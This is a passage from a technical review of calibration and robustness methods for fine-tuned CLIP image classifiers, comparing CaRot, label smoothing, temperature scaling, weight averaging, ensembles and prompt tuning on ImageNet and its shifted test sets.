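| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.933 |
| Teacher | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| CaRot's combined target | 0.839 | 0.161 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margins between the logits grow. Label smoothing makes the best margin finite, but the same for easy and hard comparisons. The loss is lowest when the dog caption's logit exceeds the wolf's and the aeroplane's by 3.3 each. With CaRot's target, the best margins are 1.6 over the wolf and 11.6 over the aeroplane.

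The quality of a soft label depends on the teacher that produces it. If dogs that look like this one are easy to recognise, a target of 0.839 makes the model underconfident. In a 2023 workshop talk, Oh and colleagues described the teacher as a gradual blend of the pretrained model, which is calibrated on many kinds of images, and the fine-tuned model, which is calibrated on ID data. The blending also moves the teacher toward the student, so its targets can become more confident as training goes on.

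Soft labels may also help with same-class collisions. If the teacher scores the differently worded captions of two dog photos as similar to both photos, it gives each caption a sizeable probability, which weakens the pressure to separate each photo from the other's caption.

*TRACER* gives another theoretical explanation for why self-distillation preserves what the model learned in pretraining. It treats the image encoder as a single matrix and the teacher as fixed. In the directions that the training images cover, the solution is then a weighted average of the pretrained matrix, with weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and the best matrix for the new task, with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the distillation strength. When $\lambda$ is 1.5, the weights are 60% and 40%, the same as in the combined target. CaRot's teacher isn't fixed and its encoders aren't linear, so the real model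 may not end up at this average.

### Results on ImageNet

On ViT-B/16, CaRot nearly restores zero-shot CLIP's calibration on shifted images and is more accurate than every other fine-tuning method in the main comparison. Lipsum-FT was the best of the earlier methods. The table shows accuracy in percent, then ECE.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Lipsum-FT | CaRot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.33 / 0.0570 | 83.30 / 0.0384 | 83.13 / 0.0470 |
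| ImageNet-V2 | 61.93 / 0.0548 | 73.60 / 0.0516 | 74.11 / 0.0367 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.71 / 0.0541 | 75.90 / 0.0426 | 77.71 / 0.0575 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.95 / 0.0967 | 49.90 / 0.1290 | 51.60 / 0.1240 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.26 / 0.0850 | 51.40 / 0.1023 | 52.71 / 0.0699 |
| ObjectNet | 54.17 / 0.0780 | 54.38 / 0.1315 | 56.60 / 0.1075 |
| Mean of the five OOD sets | 58.39 / 0.0736 | 61.04 / 0.0914 | 62.55 / 0.0791 |

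CaRot's mean OOD ECE is still slightly above zero-shot CLIP's, so fine-tuning has not improved calibration under shift on average. CaRot is better calibrated on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, slightly worse on ImageNet-R, and clearly worse on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

CaRot is more accurate than Lipsum-FT on all five shifted sets and has a lower ECE on four of them. Lipsum-FT has a lower ECE on the fifth, ImageNet-R. On ordinary ImageNet photos, Lipsum-FT has a lower ECE and is slightly more accurate, so a developer who expects mostly ordinary photos would have little reason to prefer CaRot.

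Oh and colleagues trained each ImageNet model only once because of the cost, so these results have no error bars. With test sets of this size, sampling alone gives the mean OOD accuracy a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. CaRot's lead over Lipsum-FT is much larger, at 1.5 points. The difference in OOD ECE, 0.0123, is harder to judge without repeated runs.

Another accuracy comparison, which leaves out ObjectNet, includes three more methods. CaRot has a higher mean OOD accuracy (64.03%) than the best of them, CAR-FT (62.98%). Model Stock, which averages the weights of a few fine-tuned models, has an ID accuracy of 84.1%, a percentage point above CaRot's. The three methods' results come from their own papers, which do not report ECE.

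On the larger ViT-L/14, CaRot's ID accuracy is 86.95% and its ID ECE is 0.0349, both better than FLYP's 86.19% and 0.0729. Its mean OOD accuracy is 74.13%, above FLYP's 71.44% and zero-shot CLIP's 70.93%. Its OOD ECE is 0.0737, about half of FLYP's 0.1470 and close to zero-shot CLIP's 0.0711. Oh and colleagues did not test Lipsum-FT, the strongest competitor on ViT-B/16, on ViT-L/14. They report gains on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions, but only in charts, so the size of these gains is hard to compare with the results on natural shifts.

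The choice of calibration metric does not seem to explain CaRot's advantage. According to *General Response*, the ECE values use ten bins. Adaptive ECE, which puts the same number of predictions in each bin, gave almost the same OOD results as ECE, with 0.0904 for the early version of CaRot and 0.1825 for FLYP. Class-wise ECE, which checks all the class probabilities instead of only the highest, differed little between models, at 0.0108 for CaRot, 0.0110 for FLYP and 0.0115 for zero-shot CLIP. Most of a model's 1,000 class probabilities are close to zero, which leaves little room for differences in this measure.

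### What self-distillation contributes

To separate the parts of the method, Oh and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with every combination of the two added terms, on top of either cross-entropy or the contrastive loss:

| Main loss | Added terms | ID accuracy (%) | ID ECE | Mean OOD accuracy (%) | Mean OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 81.53 | 0.0884 | 57.50 | 0.2186 |
| Cross-entropy | Orthogonality | 81.45 | 0.0874 | 59.10 | 0.2051 |
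| Cross-entropy | Self-distillation | 82.18 | 0.0601 | 60.73 | 0.1698 |
| Cross-entropy | Both | 82.20 | 0.0634 | 60.11 | 0.1762 |
| Contrastive | None | 82.69 | 0.0635 | 59.40 | 0.1836 |
| Contrastive | Orthogonality | 82.51 | 0.0651 | 59.51 | 0.1803 |
| Contrastive | Self-distillation | 83.03 | 0.0523 | 62.28 | 0.0772 |
| Contrastive | Both (CaRot) | 83.13 | 0.0470 | 62.55 | 0.0791 |

Adding self-distillation alone to the contrastive loss lowers OOD ECE by 0.1064, nearly the full 0.1100 gap between FLYP and zero-shot CLIP. Self-distillation also accounts for 2.9 of the 3.15 points by which CaRot's OOD accuracy exceeds FLYP's.

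Self-distillation improves calibration much less when the main loss is cross-entropy. It lowers OOD ECE by only 0.0488, to 0.1698, which is still more than twice the zero-shot value. However, it raises OOD accuracy by 3.2 points, slightly more than it does with the contrastive loss.

The difference is almost entirely in the model's confidence. If overconfidence accounts for the whole ECE, mean OOD confidence is the sum of accuracy and ECE. Self-distillation lowers this sum from 0.794 to 0.777 with cross-entropy, and from 0.778 to 0.700 with the contrastive loss. Lower confidence therefore accounts for one-third of the improvement in ECE with cross-entropy and nearly three-quarters with the contrastive loss, and higher accuracy accounts for the rest.

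Oh and colleagues do not isolate the cause of this interaction. One of several plausible causes is the linear classifier used in standard fine-tuning but not in contrastive fine-tuning. Its growing weights can push up confidence. The teacher copies these weights, so its soft labels would become nearly hard, and matching them would no longer limit confidence.

The learning rate may also contribute, since it is three times as high in standard fine-tuning as in FLYP. If the cross-entropy runs in the ablation kept that higher rate, the student probably moved further from the pretrained model between updates, which would have moved the teacher further too.

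The distillation signals also differ. Standard fine-tuning has no captions, so its self-distillation presumably compares only class probabilities, without the text-to-image half. The distillation strength of 1.5 was chosen for the contrastive loss and may be too low for cross-entropy. Training the cross-entropy version at several strengths and with FLYP's learning rate would show how much of the interaction is due to these settings.

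Like CaRot, *Enhancing Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Orthogonality Learning and Self-Regularization* (2024) combines orthogonality with distillation, but it trains orthogonal matrices inside both encoders and keeps the pretrained model as a fixed teacher. Adding distillation raised accuracy by 0.64% on the training classes and by 1.46% on new ones. The tests measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether this combination also keeps the model calibrated.

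### Would ordinary label smoothing be enough?

Label smoothing is cheaper because it needs no teacher. Oh and colleagues substituted it for self-distillation and kept the contrastive loss and the orthogonality penalty:

| Soft labels | ID accuracy (%) | ID ECE | Mean OOD accuracy (%) | Mean OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.51 | 0.0651 | 59.51 | 0.1803 |
| Label smoothing | 82.53 | 0.0475 | 59.60 | 0.1262 |
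| Self-distillation | 83.13 | 0.0470 | 62.55 | 0.0791 |

Label smoothing produces almost the same ID ECE as self-distillation, but its OOD ECE is 0.0471 higher. As with LP-FT, a low ID ECE does not guarantee a low OOD ECE.

About two-thirds of self-distillation's advantage over label smoothing in OOD ECE comes from its higher accuracy, again assuming that the whole ECE is overconfidence. Its OOD accuracy is 0.030 higher, while its mean confidence is only about 0.017 lower (0.705 versus 0.722). Image-dependent labels therefore help mainly by preserving the pretrained model's accuracy on shifted images, which a uniform mixture cannot do, and less by limiting average confidence.

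This is clearest on ImageNet-R, where self-distillation is 5.8 points more accurate than label smoothing but has a slightly higher ECE (0.0575 compared with 0.0526). The comparison also includes only one version of label smoothing. Stronger smoothing might lower OOD ECE further, although it would probably make the model underconfident on ordinary photos.

Mixup, another way to soften labels, trains the model on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. In the tests in *General Response*, adding Mixup to standard fine-tuning lowered OOD ECE from 0.2186 to 0.1806, but it also lowered OOD accuracy from 57.5% to 54.0%.

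### The orthogonality penalty

The early version of CaRot had no orthogonality penalty. When a reviewer asked which part of the method reduced the discrepancy between ID and OOD data, *General Response* conjectured that contrastive learning itself keeps the singular values large. The version that Oh and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2024 includes a penalty for this purpose.

An example with two uncorrelated internal features of variance 1 shows how the penalty can help. If the columns of $W_v$ are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the output features have a correlation of 0.8, the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix is 0.2, and the penalty is 1.13. Making the columns orthogonal removes the correlation and the penalty, and raises the smallest singular value to 1.

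But the penalty depends only on the matrix $W_v$ and not on the images. Suppose the internal features have a correlation of 0.9. If $W_v$ is the identity matrix, the output features are still correlated and $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.1. If $W_v$ instead rotates the features by 45 degrees, the correlation disappears and $\sigma_{\min}$ is ten times as high. The penalty is zero in both cases, so it does not favor the rotation.

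Oh and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that an orthogonal projection never gives a lower rank than any other projection. Rank is the number of independent directions in the features, and it includes even very weak ones. A covariance matrix with singular values of 1.9999 and 0.0001 has the same rank as one with two singular values of 1, but a far smaller $\sigma_{\min}$. Their measurements on the trained model support the penalty better, because they show that it raised the 20 smallest singular values.

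Higher singular values did not clearly improve the results. With the contrastive loss alone, the penalty changed OOD accuracy by 0.1 points and OOD ECE by 0.0033. With self-distillation, it lowered ID ECE by 0.0053 but raised OOD ECE by 0.0019. Oh and colleagues conclude that all three components improve OOD accuracy and calibration, but this increase in OOD ECE contradicts their conclusion about calibration.

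Five penalty strengths, from 0 to 1, gave OOD accuracies between 62.28% and 62.55% and OOD ECEs between 0.0772 and 0.0798. The model with no penalty had the lowest OOD ECE. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between runs.

The penalty helped most with cross-entropy and no self-distillation, where it raised OOD accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered OOD ECE by 0.0135. When self-distillation was already present, adding the penalty made both worse. The penalty might therefore help when nothing else protects the pretrained features, but each setting was run only once, so the evidence is weak.

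A more direct approach is to subtract the smallest singular value itself from the loss. Oh and colleagues tested this in place of the orthogonality penalty:

| Term added to contrastive loss and self-distillation | ID accuracy (%) | ID ECE | Mean OOD accuracy (%) | Mean OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.03 | 0.0523 | 62.28 | 0.0772 |
| Smallest singular value | 83.05 | 0.0536 | 62.40 | 0.0770 |
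| Orthogonality penalty | 83.13 | 0.0470 | 62.55 | 0.0791 |

The CaRot paper presents both the direct term and the orthogonality penalty as effective because the models trained with them do much better than FLYP on OOD data. But those models also use self-distillation, which FLYP lacks. Compared with self-distillation alone, the direct term changes almost nothing. The paper favors the orthogonality penalty because the direct term requires computing singular values, which takes much longer.

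The batch size may explain the lack of effect. After centering, the features of 512 images can vary in at most 511 independent directions. ViT-B/16 has 512 features, so if the code computes the covariance matrix from a single centered batch, the matrix's smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, is zero and training cannot raise it. In that case, the experiment would not have tested whether a larger $\sigma_{\min}$ helps. Using much larger batches or a running estimate of the covariance matrix would avoid the problem.

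### How strong should the distillation be?

The strength of self-distillation matters far more than that of the penalty. With the penalty fixed at 0.2, Oh and colleagues obtained these results:

| Distillation strength | ID accuracy (%) | ID ECE | Mean OOD accuracy (%) | Mean OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.51 | 0.0651 | 59.51 | 0.1803 |
| 0.5 | 83.07 | 0.0482 | 61.38 | 0.1377 |
| 1.0 | 83.23 | 0.0388 | 62.21 | 0.0997 |
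| 1.5 | 83.13 | 0.0470 | 62.55 | 0.0791 |
| 2.0 | 82.72 | 0.0634 | 62.54 | 0.0781 |

A developer without OOD data would choose a self-distillation strength of 1.0, which gives both the highest ID accuracy and the lowest ID ECE. Oh and colleagues instead chose 1.5 because of its effect on $\sigma_{\min}$, and used ID ECE to set the strength of the orthogonality penalty. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since the penalty is meant to raise $\sigma_{\min}$ and self-distillation is meant to improve ID calibration.

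CaRot's lead over Lipsum-FT in OOD calibration depends on this choice. At a strength of 1.0, CaRot's OOD ECE is 0.0997, worse than Lipsum-FT's 0.0914, and their ID ECEs are nearly equal (0.0388 and 0.0384). CaRot would still be 1.2 points more accurate on OOD data. The early version of CaRot, which used the contrastive loss and self-distillation without the penalty, had an OOD ECE of 0.0916. With the same two losses, the OOD ECE in the published ablation is 0.0772, so different settings evidently changed calibration more than adding the penalty did.

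In this experiment, $\sigma_{\min}$ led to a better choice for OOD data than ID ECE did. This gives the theory some support, but the published tables do not list $\sigma_{\min}$ at each strength, so readers cannot tell how clearly $\sigma_{\min}$ pointed to 1.5 over 1.0 or 2.0.

The results for individual test sets suggest why ID and OOD calibration need different distillation strengths. Raising the strength from 1.0 to 2.0 lowers ECE from 0.1640 to 0.1030 on ImageNet-A and from 0.1481 to 0.0829 on ObjectNet. CaRot's ECE is highest on these two sets, and the model is probably still overconfident on both. Over the same range, ECE rises from 0.0388 to 0.0634 on ordinary ImageNet photos and from 0.0405 to 0.0785 on ImageNet-R, although accuracy on ImageNet-R improves from 76.38% to 78.25%. Stronger distillation holds confidence down, so the model has probably become underconfident on these easier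 images.

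## Can temperature scaling or weight averaging do the same job?

CaRot needs a teacher model throughout training. Two corrections that take less compute can be applied after ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling removes most of CaRot's calibration advantage on shifted images, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones removes most of its accuracy advantage.

### One temperature for every image

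Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Temperature scaling divides CLIP's logit scale $s$ by a temperature $T$, which changes confidence but not accuracy. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The developer chooses $T$ using labelled in-distribution (ID) images that the model did not train on.

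Temperature scaling can fall short under shift because a single temperature may not suit both ID and shifted images. Suppose a two-class model has a margin of 3 between its logits on every ID image, which gives a confidence of 0.95, but its accuracy is only 0.82. A temperature of 1.98 reduces the margin to 1.52 and the confidence to 0.82. On shifted images, the model has a margin of 2, a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.58. The same temperature lowers the confidence to 0.73, which is still 0.15 too high. A temperature of 6.2 would correct this, but it would also lower confidence on the ID images to 0.62, far below the model's accuracy on them.

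Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, measured this effect on a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16. They used 500 ImageNet images to find the temperature at which mean confidence matched accuracy, and then applied it to three shifted sets:

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 82.1 | 0.012 |
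| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 0.040 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 57.8 | 0.054 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 50.6 | 0.101 |

On each shifted set, average confidence exceeds accuracy by an amount equal to the ECE, so the remaining calibration error is entirely overconfidence, and it grows as accuracy falls. Across all 14 of the paper's shifted test sets, which also cover text and satellite data, standard models had a mean ECE of 0.113 after temperature scaling, compared with 0.016 on in-distribution data.

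Oh and colleagues scaled each of their ViT-B/16 models with the temperature that gave the lowest ID ECE:

| Method | ID ECE | ID ECE, scaled | Mean OOD ECE | Mean OOD ECE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.0884 | 0.0463 | 0.2186 | 0.1259 |
| LP-FT | 0.0505 | 0.0382 | 0.1468 | 0.0979 |
| FLYP | 0.0635 | 0.0392 | 0.1836 | 0.1217 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.0384 | 0.0380 | 0.0914 | 0.0998 |
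| CaRot | 0.0470 | 0.0401 | 0.0791 | 0.0931 |

The zero-shot CLIP row in their table is almost certainly a copying error, because it matches FLYP's row in every column. It lists an ECE of 0.1370 on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas Kumar and colleagues measured 0.051 for scaled zero-shot CLIP, using a ViT-B/16 with nearly the same accuracy. They also measured 0.049 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.040 on ImageNet-R.

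For standard fine-tuning, LP-FT and FLYP, temperature scaling lowered OOD ECE by about the model's ID ECE before scaling. For example, FLYP's ID ECE was 0.0635, and its OOD ECE fell by 0.0619. We would expect this if the temperature removes the overconfidence on ID images and lowers confidence by a similar amount on shifted ones. The extra overconfidence caused by the shift remains.

Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of Lipsum-FT and CaRot on shifted data. CaRot's ECE fell on ImageNet and ImageNet-R but rose from 0.1240 to 0.1520 on ImageNet-A and from 0.1075 to 0.1373 on ObjectNet. CaRot may be slightly underconfident on easy images and overconfident on hard ones. If so, a temperature below 1 would raise its confidence on both, which would improve calibration on the easy images and worsen it on the hard ones. A developer with only ID data would see CaRot's ECE improve and would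 not know that its calibration on shifted data had worsened.

### How much of CaRot's advantage remains?

If every model gets its own temperature, CaRot's lead over LP-FT in OOD ECE shrinks from 0.0677 to 0.0048. Nearly all of the remaining lead comes from ImageNet-Sketch, where CaRot's ECE is 0.0802 and LP-FT's is 0.1028. LP-FT is now slightly better calibrated on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. CaRot's lead over FLYP shrinks from 0.1045 to 0.0286.

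Leaving CaRot unscaled is fairer to it, since it doesn't need the correction. Its OOD ECE without scaling is 0.0791, which is 0.0188 lower than scaled LP-FT's and 0.0123 lower than unscaled Lipsum-FT's. But this comparison uses OOD results to decide which models to scale, and a developer may not have those results.

The baselines might also improve with a better choice of temperature. After scaling, Oh and colleagues' standard model still had an ID ECE of 0.0463, while the one Kumar and colleagues tested had 0.012. Different models, and perhaps different binning, could explain the gap, but a coarse search over temperatures could also have left the higher error.

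CaRot also keeps its lead in OOD accuracy, which is 2.6 percentage points over LP-FT and 1.5 over Lipsum-FT.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight averaging can improve accuracy as well as confidence. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced a method called WiSE-FT, which mixes the zero-shot weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

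$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The averaged model is the zero-shot model at $\alpha=0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha=1$. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when there is no specific reason to choose another value. Averaging produces a single model of the original size, so prediction takes no more compute than before, and trying another $\alpha$ requires no new training.

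If fine-tuning changes only a linear classifier, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the logits. Suppose the zero-shot model favors "goldfish" over "tench" by a margin of 5 for a sketch of a goldfish, while the fine-tuned model favors "tench" by 3. At $\alpha=0.5$, the averaged model favors "goldfish" by 1, with a confidence of 0.73. If the fine-tuned model instead favors "goldfish" by 3, the average margin is 4 and the confidence is 0.98. Averaging can thus correct a mistake and lower the confidence when the two models disagree.

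This equivalence does not hold when the whole encoder changes. Averaging two deep networks trained from different random starting weights usually gives a model no better than chance. CLIP is different because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, though they call the reason an open problem.

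Weight averaging can fail if fine-tuning moves the weights too far. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports a fine-tuned model for which a middle value of $\alpha$ was not close to the best. It suggests that training had moved the weights out of the low-loss region that contains the pretrained model and most models fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images. Standard fine-tuning reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet and 68.6% on the five shifted sets. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights at $\alpha=0.5$ raised these figures to 86.8% and 76.9%. The zero-shot model had 76.6% and 73.4%, so the averaged model was more accurate than either original model on both ImageNet and the shifted sets.

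Weight averaging also makes the choice of learning rate less risky. With ViT-B/16, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies on shifted data as much as 8 points apart, so in-distribution results would not have shown which rate was safer. Even when a learning rate had reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy on shifted data, averaging recovered the loss.

### What averaging does to calibration

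Oh and colleagues applied weight averaging to four of their ViT-B/16 models. Each cell shows the fine-tuned model's value first and the averaged model's second.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | ID ECE | Mean OOD accuracy (%) | Mean OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.53 → 81.96 | 0.0884 → 0.0714 | 57.50 → 62.36 | 0.2186 → 0.1209 |
| LP-FT | 82.47 → 82.63 | 0.0505 → 0.0510 | 59.92 → 61.63 | 0.1468 → 0.1395 |
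| FLYP | 82.69 → 82.53 | 0.0635 → 0.0773 | 59.40 → 63.42 | 0.1836 → 0.1530 |
| CaRot | 83.13 → 82.36 | 0.0470 → 0.0427 | 62.55 → 63.81 | 0.0791 → 0.0791 |

With weight averaging, FLYP is 0.9 points more accurate on shifted data than CaRot without averaging. When both are averaged, CaRot leads by only 0.4 points, and FLYP is more accurate on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Averaging lowers CaRot's ID accuracy by 0.8 points. It does not change CaRot's mean OOD ECE, because small decreases on two sets cancel small increases on three.

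CaRot probably gains less because self-distillation from a running average of past weights already has a similar effect.

Weight averaging improves FLYP's calibration much less than its accuracy. After averaging, FLYP's OOD ECE is still 0.1530, about twice CaRot's. If the ECE comes entirely from overconfidence, FLYP's mean OOD confidence was 0.778 before averaging and 0.787 after, so its ECE fell only because the averaged model is right more often. For standard fine-tuning, the same calculation gives a drop in confidence from 0.794 to 0.745, which accounts for about half of the improvement in ECE.

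Oh and colleagues write that they chose $\alpha$ for each method to minimize ID ECE, but averaging raised ID ECE for both LP-FT and FLYP. At $\alpha=1$, the averaged model is the fine-tuned model, so a search that included this value could not have raised ID ECE on the same images. They may have left out $\alpha=1$ or searched on different images. They don't list the chosen weights, so it is unclear how FLYP would have done at the usual value of 0.5.

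### Averaging first, then scaling

Averaging mostly improves accuracy and temperature scaling changes only confidence, so it makes sense to combine them. Oh and colleagues report them only separately, but their tables allow a rough estimate of the combined effect. For the three overconfident models, temperature scaling lowered OOD ECE by an amount about equal to each model's ID ECE. If the same holds after averaging, OOD ECE would fall to about 0.076 for FLYP (0.1530 − 0.0773) and 0.050 for standard fine-tuning (0.1209 − 0.0714).

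Standard fine-tuning with weight averaging and temperature scaling would then be better calibrated under shift than CaRot and almost as accurate (62.36% vs. 62.55%). It would need one ordinary training run and a search over two numbers. This estimate assumes that the averaged models are overconfident on ImageNet. Their larger calibration errors on the harder test sets suggest this, but the tables don't show whether the models are overconfident or underconfident. If they are underconfident on ImageNet, scaling would raise their confidence and could make OOD calibration worse.

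### Two calibrated models instead of one

An alternative to mixing weights is to run both models and combine their predictions. Kumar and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Fit a separate temperature for each model on ID data.
2. For a new image, compute the class probabilities of both scaled models.
3. Average the two sets of probabilities and predict the class with the highest result.

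The temperatures matter because an overconfident model can determine the averaged prediction even when the other model is more accurate. Suppose zero-shot CLIP gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.75 for a sketch, and a fine-tuned model gives "tench" 0.95. The averaged probabilities are 0.60 for "tench" and 0.40 for "goldfish". If a temperature of 3 reduces the fine-tuned model's probability for "tench" to 0.73, the average becomes slightly higher for "goldfish".

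These ensembles, each pairing a standard model with a more robust one, had a mean OOD accuracy of 74.5% on 11 natural shifts, compared with 72.3% for the robust models and 65.2% for the standard models. For ImageNet, the pair was a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 and its zero-shot version. Their ensemble had an ID accuracy of 82.0%, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 81.7%, and it matched or beat the better of the two models on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

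Calibrating the two models before combining them helped moderately, raising mean OOD accuracy from 73.1% to 74.7% across 14 shifts, three of them artificial. Choosing the mixing weight by ID accuracy instead gave only 72.1%. On ImageNet-R, a plain average of the two models' logits reached 73.1% accuracy, while an average weighted for ID accuracy reached 64.7%. The fine-tuned model does better on ordinary photos, so choosing by ID accuracy gives it too much weight. A developer who chooses $\alpha$ for WiSE-FT this way runs a similar risk.

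The ensemble does less well when the shift reverses a correlation that one of the models relies on, such as that between bird and background in Waterbirds. That model is then confidently wrong, and averaging turns some of the robust model's correct answers into wrong ones. On the three artificial shifts of this kind, the ensemble's accuracy was between those of its two members.

Kumar and colleagues report the calibration of the separate models but not of the ensemble. Their figures still show that the ensemble is underconfident. It averages its two members' probabilities, so its mean confidence cannot exceed the average of theirs. On ImageNet the members' mean confidences were 82.1% and 68.1%, so the ensemble's was at most 75.1%. Its accuracy was 82.0%, so its ECE must be at least 0.069. On ImageNet-R, the same calculation gives an ECE of at least 0.116. Calibrating each model separately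 therefore does not calibrate the ensemble, which needs its own temperature.

The developer must also keep both models and run both on every image, which doubles the computation needed for prediction. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a single model to imitate the ensemble, but leave this to future work.

### A different scale for each image

A single temperature fails under shift because some images need a stronger correction than others. Lv and colleagues adjust each image separately, using the logit shift $z$, the average change in an image's logits since fine-tuning began. Their method, Shift-Aware Calibration (SAC), multiplies the fine-tuned model's logits by

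$$\gamma=1.10\,e^{-15z}.$$

They compute $z$ from the similarities before applying CLIP's logit scale, so its values are small. If fine-tuning has not changed an image's similarities, $\gamma$ is 1.10 and confidence rises slightly. At a shift of about 0.006, $\gamma$ is 1 and confidence stays the same. At 0.02 it is 0.81, and at 0.05 it is 0.52, which has the same effect as a temperature of 1.9. The factor is always positive, so the predicted class does not change.

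SAC needs no labels for the images it corrects, and Lv and colleagues used the same two constants in all their main experiments. Distance-aware calibration instead sets a correction for each class, using the text vectors of the class names.

They also propose a stronger version, SAC-Plus, which squares $\gamma$ when it is below 0.9 or above 1. This creates a jump at 0.9, where an image with a $\gamma$ just above the threshold keeps that factor, while one just below it gets about 0.81. The jump conflicts with their argument for the exponential formula, that similar images should not get abruptly different corrections.

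The tests used five methods of training prompt vectors for CLIP ViT-B/16. On images from shifted domains, SAC lowered the mean ECE from 0.0422 to 0.0327, with reductions ranging from 0.0021 for PromptSRC to 0.0153 for KgCoOp. On new classes, SAC lowered the mean only from 0.0531 to 0.0488 and raised PromptSRC's ECE. SAC-Plus lowered the mean to 0.0419 and reduced ECE for all five methods.

Ordinary temperature scaling is still competitive with SAC when labelled data from the right distribution are available. On the classes used for training, mean ECE was 0.0439 without correction, 0.0331 with SAC and 0.0300 with a temperature fitted for each dataset. SAC gave lower ECE for three of the five methods, but temperature scaling had a larger advantage for the other two.

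These results may not carry over to full fine-tuning, where the similarities can change much more. If all of an image's similarities rose by 0.1, which is harmless in itself, SAC would multiply the logits by 0.25 and make the model far less confident. After standard fine-tuning, the outputs also come from a trained linear classifier and are not cosine similarities, so the constant 15 might not suit their range.

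SAC also requires the original model's logits for every test image. If training changed only the text prompts, both versions share the same image features, so this adds little computation. After full fine-tuning, the developer has to keep the original image encoder as well and run it on every image. A calibrated ensemble needs the same extra memory and computation, but it can also correct wrong predictions, while SAC changes only their confidence.

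## What changes when only prompts or small adapters are trained?

Training a few thousand parameters instead of all of CLIP still harms its calibration, but less. Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, trained a text prompt on 16 images per ImageNet class. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 66.73% to 71.44%, while mean ECE on four shifted sets rose from 0.0479 to 0.0718, 1.5 times the zero-shot value. In tests by Oh and colleagues, standard fine-tuning roughly tripled ECE on shifted data, but it also raised ImageNet accuracy by 13 points, compared with about 5 for the trained prompt.

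### Prompts, adapters and low-rank updates

Prompt tuning replaces the words around a class name with trainable vectors. The best-known method, CoOp (Context Optimization), puts a few of these vectors before the class name, so the text encoder receives $[v_1,\dots,v_M,\text{class}]$. The vectors have the same size as the encoder's word vectors but need not match any real words. Training minimizes cross-entropy and changes only these vectors. With four vectors of 512 numbers each, CoOp trains 2,048 parameters and shares them across all classes.

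CoCoOp, a later version of CoOp, adjusts the prompt to each image. MaPLe puts trainable vectors into both the image and text encoders, and Lv and colleagues used it to track calibration during training. KgCoOp adds a penalty that keeps the text vectors close to those from a hand-written prompt.

Adapters work on the encoders' outputs. CLIP-Adapter passes a feature vector through small extra layers and blends the result with the original. TaskRes adds a trainable correction to each class's text vector. TIP-Adapter stores the features of the labelled training images in a cache and raises a class's logit when a new image resembles the stored images of that class. The encoders never change, so a developer can compute the features once and reuse them throughout training.

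LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes weights inside an encoder, but only in a restricted way. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a 768 by 768 matrix and the rank is 4, $B$ and $A$ together have 6,144 entries, about 1% of the 589,824 in $W_0$.

Freezing the image encoder prevents its features from drifting, but cross-entropy loss still falls as the margins between logits widen. At CLIP's logit scale, small changes to the text vectors are enough to widen those margins.

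Two kinds of test are common for these methods, and papers often report both as "generalization". The first keeps the ImageNet classes but changes the images, as in the other covariate-shift experiments. The second trains on half of a dataset's classes and tests on the other half, so the images come from the same source but the classes are new. CoOp's ECE is about twice as high in the second test as in the first, while MaPLe's is nearly the same in both.

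### Shifted images and the logit range

CoOp hardly changed accuracy on two of the shifted sets, so the changes in ECE there mostly reflect its effect on confidence. On ImageNet-A, Wang, Li and Wei measured 47.81% accuracy both before and after tuning, but ECE rose from 0.0834 to 0.1534. On ImageNet-R, accuracy went from 73.98% to 73.74% and ECE fell from 0.0351 to 0.0080. The simplest explanation is that zero-shot CLIP was overconfident on ImageNet-A and underconfident on ImageNet-R, and that tuning raised its confidence on both.

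Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, attribute the rise in confidence to the logit range, the difference between an image's highest and lowest logits:

$$R(l)=\max_k l_k-\min_k l_k.$$

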